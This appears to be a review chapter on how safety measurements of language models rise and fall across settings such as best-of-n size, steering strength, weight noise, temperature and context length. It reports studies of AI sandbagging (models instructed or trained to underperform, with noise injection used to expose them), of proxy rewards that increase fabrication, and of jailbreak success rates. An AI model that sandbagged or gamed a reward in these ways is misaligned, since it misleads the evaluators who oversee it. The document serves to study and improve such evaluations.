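Even with perfect knowledge of the reward, moving K nats away from the original model can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), which gives the first term in the minimum. The second term comes from the limited data. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and choosing any other response brings no expected gain because nothing is known about it. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, which gives the logarithm.

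Optimization therefore stops being useful at around K = log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples. A grid that extends well past the peak for one reward model may end before the peak once the developer retrains the model on more data.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They then swept N, the number of candidates in best-of-n, over logarithmically spaced values, recorded the highest true reward on the grid, and tested which function of M best fit the growth of that peak. The table gives R², the share of variation that each function explains, for three of the best-of-n experiments. In the noisy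 experiments, about a third of the labels differed from the clean version.

| Proxy size and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than anything faster. It is harder to distinguish from growth as √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between M = 600 and M = 300,000 and is almost linear in log M over that range. The square root did fit significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels were clean. The measured peaks are also only the highest points on a grid that ends at 8,192, so they are too low for any proxy whose true reward was still rising there.

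The theory predicts that the true reward plateaus as K grows. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, so a larger K can't lower the true reward on average. That average can fall only if the proxy makes poorer use of its data.

### A plateau under a KL penalty

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) observed a plateau in reinforcement learning, using a much finer measurement grid than most studies. They trained two small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, each against a proxy reward model built on Qwen and another built on Llama. Both proxies had learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs. Training lasted 600 steps and included a conventional KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. Every ten steps, the model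 answered 500 test prompts, and the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the true reward.

The proxy reward kept climbing, but the true reward leveled off. In the first run of the Qwen model against the Qwen proxy, the true reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The share of the proxy gain that the true reward did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Averaged over three runs for each pairing, that share ended between 41% and 66%. After its peak, the true reward fell by only 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations.

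Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the model can drift. This fits the falls that Gao and colleagues observed, because their main reinforcement learning runs had no penalty. When Gao and colleagues did apply one, the true reward settled earlier but followed the same curve against divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. On this reading, the true reward would still fall if the model drifted far enough. Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence for this, since loosening the penalty to 0.001 produced a loss of 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But that was a single exploratory run, and Gao and colleagues warn that their own result may be sensitive to other training settings.

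Wang and colleagues also found no rise and fall under best-of-n, which they tested up to n = 256. This is weak evidence against a reversal, because on the worked curve above, the true reward at n = 256 is still within half a percent of its peak.

Two of the researchers' measurement decisions affected what they could see. In a pilot, the model's divergence had already passed 4 nats before the first scheduled test, so they switched to testing every ten steps and ran the pilot again. They also smoothed the curve before measuring the loss after the peak. Subtracting the final raw reading from the highest one tends to overstate the loss, because noise usually inflates the highest of many readings. In simulations with no true loss, this subtraction gave an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the biggest loss in the real runs. Smoothing first reduced the false loss to 0.02.

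### What the plateau conceals

An average can stay flat while particular behaviors change a lot. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, for which the honest reply is that the model can't verify the item. They also asked 300 real factual questions. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Model | Proxy | Fabricated details, before → after | Real questions unanswered, before → after |
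|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83% → 97% | 10% → 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 95% → 100% | 21% → 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 83% → 17% | 10% → 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 95% → 30% | 21% → 98% |

Fabrication rose under the Qwen proxy and fell steeply under the Llama proxy, although the two were equally accurate, because they rewarded different responses. On responses from the untrained models, the Qwen proxy scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy did not score them higher on the Qwen model's responses, and by the end of that model's training it gave clearly higher scores to replies that deflected the question. The true reward penalized fabrication throughout, but this barely affected its average because few ordinary test prompts are about things that don't exist.

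The Llama proxy also did not make the models more honest in any useful sense, because they mostly stopped answering and typically explained how the user could look the fact up. The Llama model's rate of correct answers to real questions fell from 35% to 2%. An evaluation that tracked only fabrication would have counted this change in behavior as a safety success.

The reward curves have a point every ten steps, but fabrication, the behavior that matters most to safety, was measured only at the start and end of training because the team saved no checkpoints in between. Two measurements are too coarse to show whether the fabrication rate fell steadily from 83% to 17% or rose first.

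### Best-of-n behind an imperfect safety filter

Many systems draw N candidate responses, discard those that a safety model flags, and return the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this method can become more dangerous as N grows.

The failure has two stages. First, the filter wrongly passes some unsafe responses, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. Then the reward model picks the top scorer from what is left, and if the unsafe responses tend to score highly, selection amplifies a rare error into a common one. To bound the risk, choose any score t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system is certain to return an unsafe response if no safe candidate scores above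 t and at least one unsafe candidate does. The probability of returning an unsafe response is therefore at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Then a = 0 and b = 0.01, and the bound is 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. Testing the filter alone would not reveal this, since its error rate could be as low as 1%. Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk can approach 100% even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

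The same expression shows how a dangerous range can lie between two safe readings. In an invented example, all responses pass the filter, the top-scoring 0.1% are safe, the next 1.9% are unsafe, and the rest are safe. The bound is exact in this case.

| Candidates N | Probability of returning an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 16 | 26% |
| 156 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Tests at N = 1 and N = 5,000 would both find a rate below 2%.

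Wachi and colleagues' own simulation shows no such recovery. They made 1% of draws unsafe but able to pass the filter, and made the reward model's scores noisier for these than for safe responses. When the system returned a response, the probability that it was unsafe rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192. With equal noise, this probability fell to zero by N = 32, so a larger N does no harm by itself.

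The effect was much smaller with real language models. The team drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5 7B, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to decide which responses were really unsafe. They then ranked the same filtered responses with two different reward models, Beaver and Skywork. The table splits the unsafe results according to whether the system had a safe alternative. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

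| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe candidate available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Drawing more candidates (a larger N) makes the system more likely to have at least one safe response to return. With Beaver, unsafe responses that score highest more than cancel this benefit, so safety worsens as N grows. With Skywork they don't, so safety improves, even though the responses, filter and safety labels are identical. An evaluator who measured the effect of N with one reward model therefore could not assume that it would have the same direction with another.

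Replacing the filter with Google's ShieldGemma while keeping Beaver gave a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%. These rates exclude cases in which the filter rejected every candidate. With ShieldGemma, such cases fell from 14% at N = 1 to 1% at N = 256, so counting them as safe makes the rise steeper, from roughly 10% to 15% of all prompts.

Wachi and colleagues also tried limiting how strongly selection can concentrate on a few high-scoring responses. This caps the risk at a level that does not depend on N, but it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has already passed. With Skywork at N = 256, the limited version was less safe than plain selection, returning unsafe responses 8.7% of the time rather than 6.8%. But plain selection has no such cap, and Wachi and colleagues caution that Skywork's good results up to N = 256 don't guarantee the same at larger N.

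## Experiments inside the model: steering strength and added noise

Steering and weight noise both change a model's internal computation, and both damage its output at high enough settings. A response curve for either one therefore reflects both the behavior under study and general breakdown. Whether the curve shows a reversal depends on how far the sweep goes and how the measure scores broken answers.

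### Refusal that rises and collapses

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognizable topic or behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To find a refusal feature, they ran the models on a request for hacking instructions followed by a refusal, kept the features that were active across several words of the refusal, and chose the one that was most effective for steering. They then steered the models with that feature's direction at one layer.

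In the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions, the refusal rate on unsafe requests rose to a peak at steering strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, then collapsed to near zero. The table compares no steering with steering in the peak range on two public prompt sets (XSTest and WildGuard) and a mixture of several others.

| Model | Prompt set | Unsafe requests refused, unsteered → steered | Safe requests refused, unsteered → steered |
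|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
| 1.7 billion | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Mixture | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% |
| 4 billion | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| 4 billion | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| 4 billion | Mixture | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

He and colleagues report peak refusal rates on unsafe requests of 40–77% for the smaller model and 90–95% for the larger one, excluding WildGuard, where the larger model refused only 54.9%. They plot the curves but don't list the steering strengths they tested, so readers can't tell from the text how closely those strengths surround the peak.

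An evaluator who compared no steering with a single large strength would conclude that this feature suppresses refusal, even though moderate strengths increase it. Knowing where refusal peaks isn't enough to choose a strength, because steering also makes the model refuse safe requests. In the larger model, it raised refusal of safe requests more than refusal of unsafe ones on every prompt set. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal rose by 26.5 percentage points for unsafe requests and 48.4 for safe ones.

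He and colleagues think the collapse happens because strong steering disrupts the model's reasoning. Their measure can't confirm this because it counts both gibberish and harmful help as non-refusals. A response counts as a refusal only if it contains at least one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Strong steering could also make the model more likely to use a refusal phrase that isn't on the list, as the theory of single-word probabilities predicts. The near-zero refusal rates therefore don't show that the model started helping with harmful requests.

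When the team steered with a randomly chosen feature as a control, refusal of unsafe requests fell from as much as 76% to near zero, which suggests that steering causes general damage. The refusal feature therefore presumably raises refusals only while its specific effect outweighs that damage.

### Differences that vanish at high strength

Testing a single steering strength can mislead even when refusal only rises with strength. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks that a text model can't perform. The directions were clearly distinct geometrically. Yet in the main results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of them at strength 100 made the model refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts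 and 93–100% of benign ones. The team concluded that all eleven act as one control knob and differ mainly in the style of the refusals they produce.

A model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for differences between directions. The appendix contains a sweep over lower strengths, and the ranges below cover all eleven directions. (The readings at strength 100 differ slightly from those in the main results.)

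| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Gap between highest and lowest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 9 points |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 44 points |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 53 points |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 12 points |

At strength 30, the direction built from incomplete questions produced 38% over-refusal, and the one built from professional advice produced 82%. Over-refusal never fell between strengths 10 and 100 for any direction, but the gap between directions widened and then narrowed, because the curves started close together, rose at different rates and met again at the ceiling. Comparing the directions only at strength 10 or only at strength 100 would miss most of the gap.

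The claim about one control knob holds in a weaker form. Six combinations of direction and strength in the sweep give over-refusal between 65% and 71%, and in all six the model refuses 95–100% of harmful prompts. The directions therefore offer a similar trade-off but need different strengths to reach the same point on it. A plot of harmful-prompt refusal against over-refusal shows this, but a table at one fixed strength can't because it shows the directions at different points on the trade-off.

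The choice of 100 also seems inconsistent with the team's stated rule, which was to take the smallest strength that reaches 90% refusal of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a threshold. In the sweep, strength 10 already reaches 90% for ten of the eleven directions, with over-refusal of at most 29%.

Joad and colleagues report that the unsteered model refuses 50% of harmful prompts and 50% of benign ones, because they built the test set so that it had refused half of each. With 50% as the first point, Gemma's over-refusal curve would be non-monotonic, dropping to 20–29% at strength 10 and then climbing. But when the team ran an unsteered Llama model in a sweep on this kind of test set, it refused 26% of benign prompts. Gemma's apparent drop may likewise come from how the team selected prompts, and confirming whether it does would require measuring Gemma again at strength 0.

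In one set of results, where the team steered Llama with directions built from sparse-autoencoder features, refusal of harmful prompts fell for seven of the eleven directions as the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The team nevertheless described refusal as rising monotonically with strength. The largest drop was from 97% to 77%, and others were from 96% to 83% and from 98% to 86%. Each rate is based on 100 harmful prompts, so a 20-point drop is too large to attribute to sampling noise. The main results show only strength 1.2, which is past the peak for these seven directions.

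### Choices at the edge of the grid

A tool-calling model can issue commands to other software, for example to change a record or send a message. In *PRISM* (October 2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues steered six such models toward or away from harmful tool calls. In one test scenario, the user asks the model to screen out job applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighborhoods.

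The team tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction, measured in units of how much activations normally vary along the steering direction. They chose among them using 17 scenarios that they kept out of the final test:

- They rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than five percentage points, or that raised any of four rates of malformed or broken output by more than five points.
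- Among the remaining strengths, they found the largest change in the number of tool calls that alter something.
- They then took the smallest strength whose effect was within one standard error of that best result.
- If no strength helped, they recorded 0.

The first step guards against the problem in the refusal experiment above. If harmful calls disappear because the model can no longer write a valid command, the setting fails the checks and isn't counted as a safety improvement.

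For Qwen3.5 9B, the rule selected +8, the largest value on the grid. In the final test, this strength raised the share of responses with an unsafe call from 0% to 76.5%. The rule favors small strengths, so it would have selected a smaller one if any acceptable option had come within one standard error of +8. The curve was probably still rising where the grid ended. Bonás and colleagues warn that their selected strengths don't establish optima beyond the grid, so 76.5% may not be an upper limit on how badly steering could compromise this model.

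To reduce unsafe calls in Ministral 3 8B, the rule chose a value at the opposite edge of the grid, −0.25, which was the weakest strength available. This lowered the rate from 20.6% to 14.6%. The next value, twice as large, either broke one of the limits or added too little benefit. No strength between the two was tested, so it is unknown whether one would have done better. In 2026, researchers working with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, also found that their coefficient had a non-monotonic effect and warned that untested values might do better.

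The search for a steering strength that reduces unsafe calls failed for the two Qwen models because neither made a call that altered anything when unsteered, across the 340 responses used to choose the strength. No strength could reduce the count below zero, so the rule recorded a strength of 0. In the final test, which used different scenarios, the unsteered models made unsafe calls in 19 of 800 responses for the 9-billion-parameter model and 8 of 800 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

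The results tables list the effect of this "intervention" as 0.00 points, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00. The effect is zero by definition because the team reused the baseline responses for these rows, so the narrow interval isn't evidence that steering doesn't help. The team also states that the rows don't test suppression. The 340 responses carry less information than 340 independent ones would, because they come from 17 scenarios, each in five languages with four samples per language.

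Even at a fixed steering strength, the measured size of an effect can depend on which judge model labels tool calls as unsafe. For Llama 3.1 70B at strength −4, the estimated reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points across judge models. The direction was the same with every judge, but whether a model meets a threshold such as "fewer than 10% unsafe" could depend on the judge used.

### A smooth curve in vision-language models

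In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to abstain when the image doesn't clearly support an answer. The models then declined many questions they would otherwise have answered. For each layer, the researchers computed a steering vector, the difference between the mean activations for declined and answered questions, and added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. A strength α of 1 shifts the activations by the full difference.

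The table shows the effect at strength 1 on Qwen3-VL 8B, for two benchmarks of questions about everyday images.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | Direction subtracted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| VQA-v2 | None | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2 | Direction added | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| GQA | Direction subtracted | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| GQA | None | 53% | 28% | 19% |
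| GQA | Direction added | 45% | 39% | 16% |

When Gupta and Chakraborty varied the steering strength α, behavior typically changed smoothly and monotonically in all three models. This is evidence against a sharp reversal within the range they tested, but only weak evidence about higher strengths. They don't list the sweep's values in the text. Adding the direction at strength 1 had raised abstention on VQA-v2 only to 45%, and they report that moderate strengths caused no catastrophic loss of output quality. The Qwen3 refusal curves collapsed only when steering was strong enough to disrupt the model, so a sweep that stops before that point would look smooth whether or not a collapse occurs at higher strengths.

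Some of their measures also had little chance of turning. One is alignment with the refusal direction **r**, which is the projection of the activations **h** onto it. At the steered layer, adding α**r** gives

(**h** + α**r**) · **r** / ‖**r**‖ = **h** · **r** / ‖**r**‖ + α‖**r**‖.

The second term grows in proportion to α, so alignment at that layer increases linearly with α, regardless of what the model then writes.

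A response counted as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "cannot determine" or "not visible". If too much steering garbled the output, these phrases would probably disappear and the response would count as an answer. When the direction is added, this would lower the abstention rate and bend the curve downward. When the direction is subtracted, the abstention rate is supposed to fall anyway, so garbled output would look like a successful intervention.

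The share of correct answers is a more demanding test than the abstention rate. On GQA, subtracting the direction reduced abstention by 23 points, but only 10 of those points became correct answers and the other 13 became errors. With abstention down to 5%, a stronger intervention could turn few more abstentions into correct answers and could still make the model get wrong what it had got right. So accuracy could peak at a moderate strength while abstention keeps falling toward zero.

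### Weight noise as a test for hidden ability

Evaluators might miss a reversal in steering experiments, but they look for one in a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposes adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should only lower accuracy if the model is already performing as well as it can. But if the model is sandbagging, a little noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill, so accuracy would rise and then fall.

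The team increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. For each seed, they calculated the improvement ratio by dividing the highest accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it, and they kept the largest of the five ratios. Models that underperformed on purpose had average ratios from 1.18 to 10.29, depending on the model and benchmark, while models that were trying their best had ratios from 1.00 to 1.14.

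A coarse grid could easily have missed the effect. The team looked more closely at two models they had instructed to underperform. In the initial sweep, the best noise levels were 0.0004 for Mistral 7B and 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B. A sweep in steps of 0.002 would skip both. Testing only the two ends of the range would mainly show damage, because the models' output became incoherent above 0.01.

### Why the maximum overstates the improvement

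When the score is a maximum, a finer grid tends to inflate it, because the highest of many measurements is partly high by chance, as in the reinforcement learning runs with a KL penalty. The score therefore tends to exceed 1 even if weight noise has no effect on the model's ability.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% at every noise level and each noisy copy answers a new random set of questions. The table gives the approximate average ratio of the highest measured accuracy to the true accuracy.

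| Noisy copies tested | Ratio with 200 questions | Ratio with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 500 | 1.18 | 1.08 |

Tice and colleagues tested 500 noisy copies, using 100 noise levels with five seeds each. The bias is probably smaller in their experiments than in the table, because their copies answered the same questions and very small noise changes few answers. Some of their honest models had a ratio of exactly 1.00. But any error still tends to push the ratio up. At the smallest noise levels the model is almost identical to the original, so the maximum can hardly fall below the baseline, while any score that is high by chance can raise it. A baseline that is low by chance inflates the ratio further, since the baseline is the denominator.

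The same effect complicates another of their results. They present sampling more seeds as a way to recover hidden performance, and the best accuracy kept rising up to 100 seeds. But the maximum of a set of noisy readings also rises with the size of the set, so the trend alone doesn't show that they recovered it.

Luck is unlikely to explain the study's largest effects. In one setting, Mistral Large solved about 67% of 30 problems when given a note implying that good arithmetic scores would prevent its deployment. Two copies with added noise each solved all 30. If errors were independent, a model with a true accuracy of two-thirds would solve all 30 by chance about once in 190,000 attempts. A ratio of 1.18 is much harder to interpret, because an honest model reached 1.14 in the same study.

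### A weaker signal in the auditing game

A harder test in December 2025 gave a less encouraging result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team trained models to underperform without being detected and another team tried to identify them. Two models in the final game, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers tried weight noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

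The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed normally. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the reported spreads, 0.116 and 0.076, were both larger than the gap between the averages. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal task only about two times in three.

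Individual curves were no clearer. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two benchmarks, but noise sometimes also helped the models when they were given the password, often by only slightly less. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method is unreliable and doesn't distinguish sandbagging from an honest model's failure to show its full ability. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag. But training a model to hide its ability doesn't always prevent the test from working, since two password-locked models in the 2024 experiments had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

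Taking the highest score among the noisy copies could by itself produce an average of about 1.038 on normal tasks, though some of the gain may be real improvement. An evaluator can remove this selection bias by testing both the highest-scoring noisy copy and the original on new questions. This requires more runs of a method that Taylor and colleagues found compute-intensive on long tasks. It also leaves their other problem unsolved, because a gain that holds up on new questions could still come from an honest model that underperformed with the original prompt.

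## Behavioral tests across temperature, context length and reasoning effort

Users and developers change temperature, context length and reasoning effort in ordinary use. Researchers can test these settings on commercial models through the same interface that customers use, whereas steering and weight noise require access to a model's internals.

### What temperature does to token probabilities

Temperature T divides every token's score s before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so the probability of token i is

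p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

This is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling. If one token is nine times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is 81 times as probable at 0.5 and three times as probable at 2.

The mathematics is the same as for steering, with 1/T in place of steering strength. As temperature rises, the most probable token only loses probability. A token whose logit is below the top token's but above the vocabulary average gains probability up to some temperature, then loses it.

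In a hypothetical example, a model at temperature 1 starts its reply with a refusal word 90% of the time, a compliant word 9% of the time, and one of 100 irrelevant tokens the remaining 1% of the time.

| Temperature | Refusal word | Compliant word | Irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.6 | 63.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% |
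| 2 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 7.4% | 76.7% |

A temperature sweep from 0 to 1 would show compliance only rising, because it peaks at about 1.6. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, which moves the fall to a higher temperature or removes it. Without the irrelevant tokens, the probability of the compliant word in this example would rise toward 50% and never fall. But a real reply has hundreds of tokens, and a few stray ones can make it unusable, so usable harmful answers may start to decline at a lower temperature than the table suggests.

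### One response or the worst of many

The effect of temperature depends heavily on how an evaluator combines repeated responses. The one-shot rate is the average chance that a single response is harmful. The worst-of-many rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of K responses is harmful. If each response to a prompt has probability p of being harmful, and responses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in K is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

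Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separated the two rates by repeating an experiment that had led some evaluators to test only at temperature 0. In the original experiment, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model picked the worst one for the final judgment. With that many tries, a prompt that yields a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one.

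Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under every configuration, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 to the earlier range, which had ended at 1.0. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the worst-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. They conclude that the configuration itself had little effect and that most of the apparent danger came from sampling varied output many times. The 7-billion-parameter version, however, showed a clearer upward trend in its one-shot rate.

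The proposed explanation is that a higher temperature spreads risk across prompts. Some prompts that almost always produced harmful answers do so less often, while others go from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one. A hypothetical example with 100 prompts shows how much this can matter.

| Temperature | Chance of a harmful response | One-shot rate | Worst-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
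| Low | 100% for 20 prompts, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| High | 80% for 20 prompts, 5% for 80 | 20% | 94% |

The two rates can move in opposite directions. If only 10 prompts had the 80% chance at high temperature and the other 90 had 5%, the one-shot rate would fall to 12.5% while the worst-of-49 rate rose to 93%. A paper that reports a reversal in "the attack success rate" therefore has to specify which rate reversed.

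Judge errors also matter more when each prompt is scored by its worst response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 49 responses for 39% of prompts whose responses are all harmless. The error rate may also change with temperature, because higher temperatures produce stranger text. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier flagged replies consisting only of special tokens, so they filtered those replies out.

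This makes the results above temperature 1 hard to interpret. In a second experiment, with 160 prompts from another benchmark, Chouldechova and colleagues found a worst-of-50 rate of 83% for the 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 2.0. But they point out that many of those prompts, such as a request for tips on using dating apps, aren't harmful. Their judge labels each response as a success or a failure and gives no separate score for coherence. A grader that gives gibberish a zero, as StrongREJECT does, would be better for testing whether real harm falls at high temperatures.

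### Temperature sweeps from 0 to 1

*The Instability of Safety* reports a possible reversal within the usual temperature range. It covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, tested on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Five random seeds per setting gave 17,520 responses at each temperature. The share of responses that fully complied changed non-monotonically and was lowest, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0.

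That fall is probably too large to be noise. The response labels reported for the individual models imply an average compliance rate of about 6% over all four temperatures. If the 3.0% at the highest temperature also covers all four models, the rate at the three lower temperatures must average about 7%. The gap between 3.0% and 7% is roughly four standard errors, even if the 20 responses to each prompt at a given temperature carry no more information than one. The evidence for the earlier rise, and therefore for a full reversal, is much weaker because the paper plots the other three rates without listing them or giving intervals.

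The fall may also be weak evidence about safety. The paper suggests that responses at temperature 1.0 were less coherent and failed to engage with the request. The judge could choose only among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, so it had no category for garbled answers.

Counting incoherent replies as failures can instead produce a failure rate that rises with temperature. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) counted both harmful and incoherent replies as failures. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. Its failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater calls these differences statistically stable because of the large number of responses, but repeated answers to one prompt don't show how much the result would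 change with other prompts. If incoherence increases with temperature, it raises this failure rate and lowers the compliance rate in *The Instability of Safety*.

Broadwater then compared four models on about 225 prompts, but with fewer responses at higher temperatures: 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. This would distort any count of prompts that fail at least once, though it doesn't bias the average failure rate per response. A prompt with a constant failure rate of 2% has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 responses but only a 33% chance in 20, so the count could fall as temperature rises even if the failure rate stayed the same.

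The stated reason for this schedule is that intermittent failures show up in fewer samples when output is more random. But Broadwater also found that estimates settled more slowly at higher temperatures, and *The Instability of Safety* recommends taking more samples at those temperatures.

### Padding an agent's context

Longer contexts can change a model's refusals and also weaken its ability to complete tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested both effects in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The study used the public tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, in the version with the most detailed instructions, so that difficulty with planning would not limit performance. This left 44 harmful tasks, along with benign ones for comparison.

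The team inserted between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding and ran each setting with at least three random seeds. They measured the refusal rate and a harm score, which records how much of a harmful task the agent completed. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task description. The four models behaved quite differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. In an extra test at 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than at 200,000.
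- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the context grew. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while the main text puts it at half the starting value.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 had a harm score that rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens. Near the model's maximum context length, its refusal rate jumped and the harm score returned to roughly its starting level.
- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle in the test.

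GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rises with context length and then falls, and a sweep that stopped at 200,000 tokens would have missed the fall. The rise is from about 2 refusals to about 17 out of 44 tasks, a difference of more than four standard errors. The fall is less certain because the text gives no refusal rate for 800,000 tokens. No length was tested between 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, so the refusal rate could peak well above 40% in that range.

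An endpoint comparison would miss the rise and fall in DeepSeek's harm score, because the first and last readings are nearly equal. But the rise was slight, and the error bars in these plots show only one standard deviation. Hadeliya and colleagues describe the same pattern in several categories of harm. Each of those curves is based on only five or six tasks, since the 44 tasks are split across eight categories.

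### Refusal and lost ability

The benign tasks show how much of the drop in harm scores comes from lost ability. GPT-4.1-nano's score on benign tasks fell by half, from 80% to 40%, as padding increased to 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmful tasks fell further, to about a third of its original value. The rise in refusals can account for the difference. If the share of harmful tasks it attempts drops from 95% to 60%, and it completes half as much of what it attempts, its harm score should fall to 0.5 × 0.60/0.95, or 32% of the original. This assumes that refused tasks earn no credit, which is only approximately true.

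Grok 4 Fast is a clearer case. Its score on benign tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000. Its refusal rate also fell, but that alone overstates the danger, because the agent could no longer carry out the tasks it didn't refuse. The danger would be greatest at a context length where refusals have fallen but ability has not, and an evaluator could find that length only by plotting both measures on a fine enough grid.

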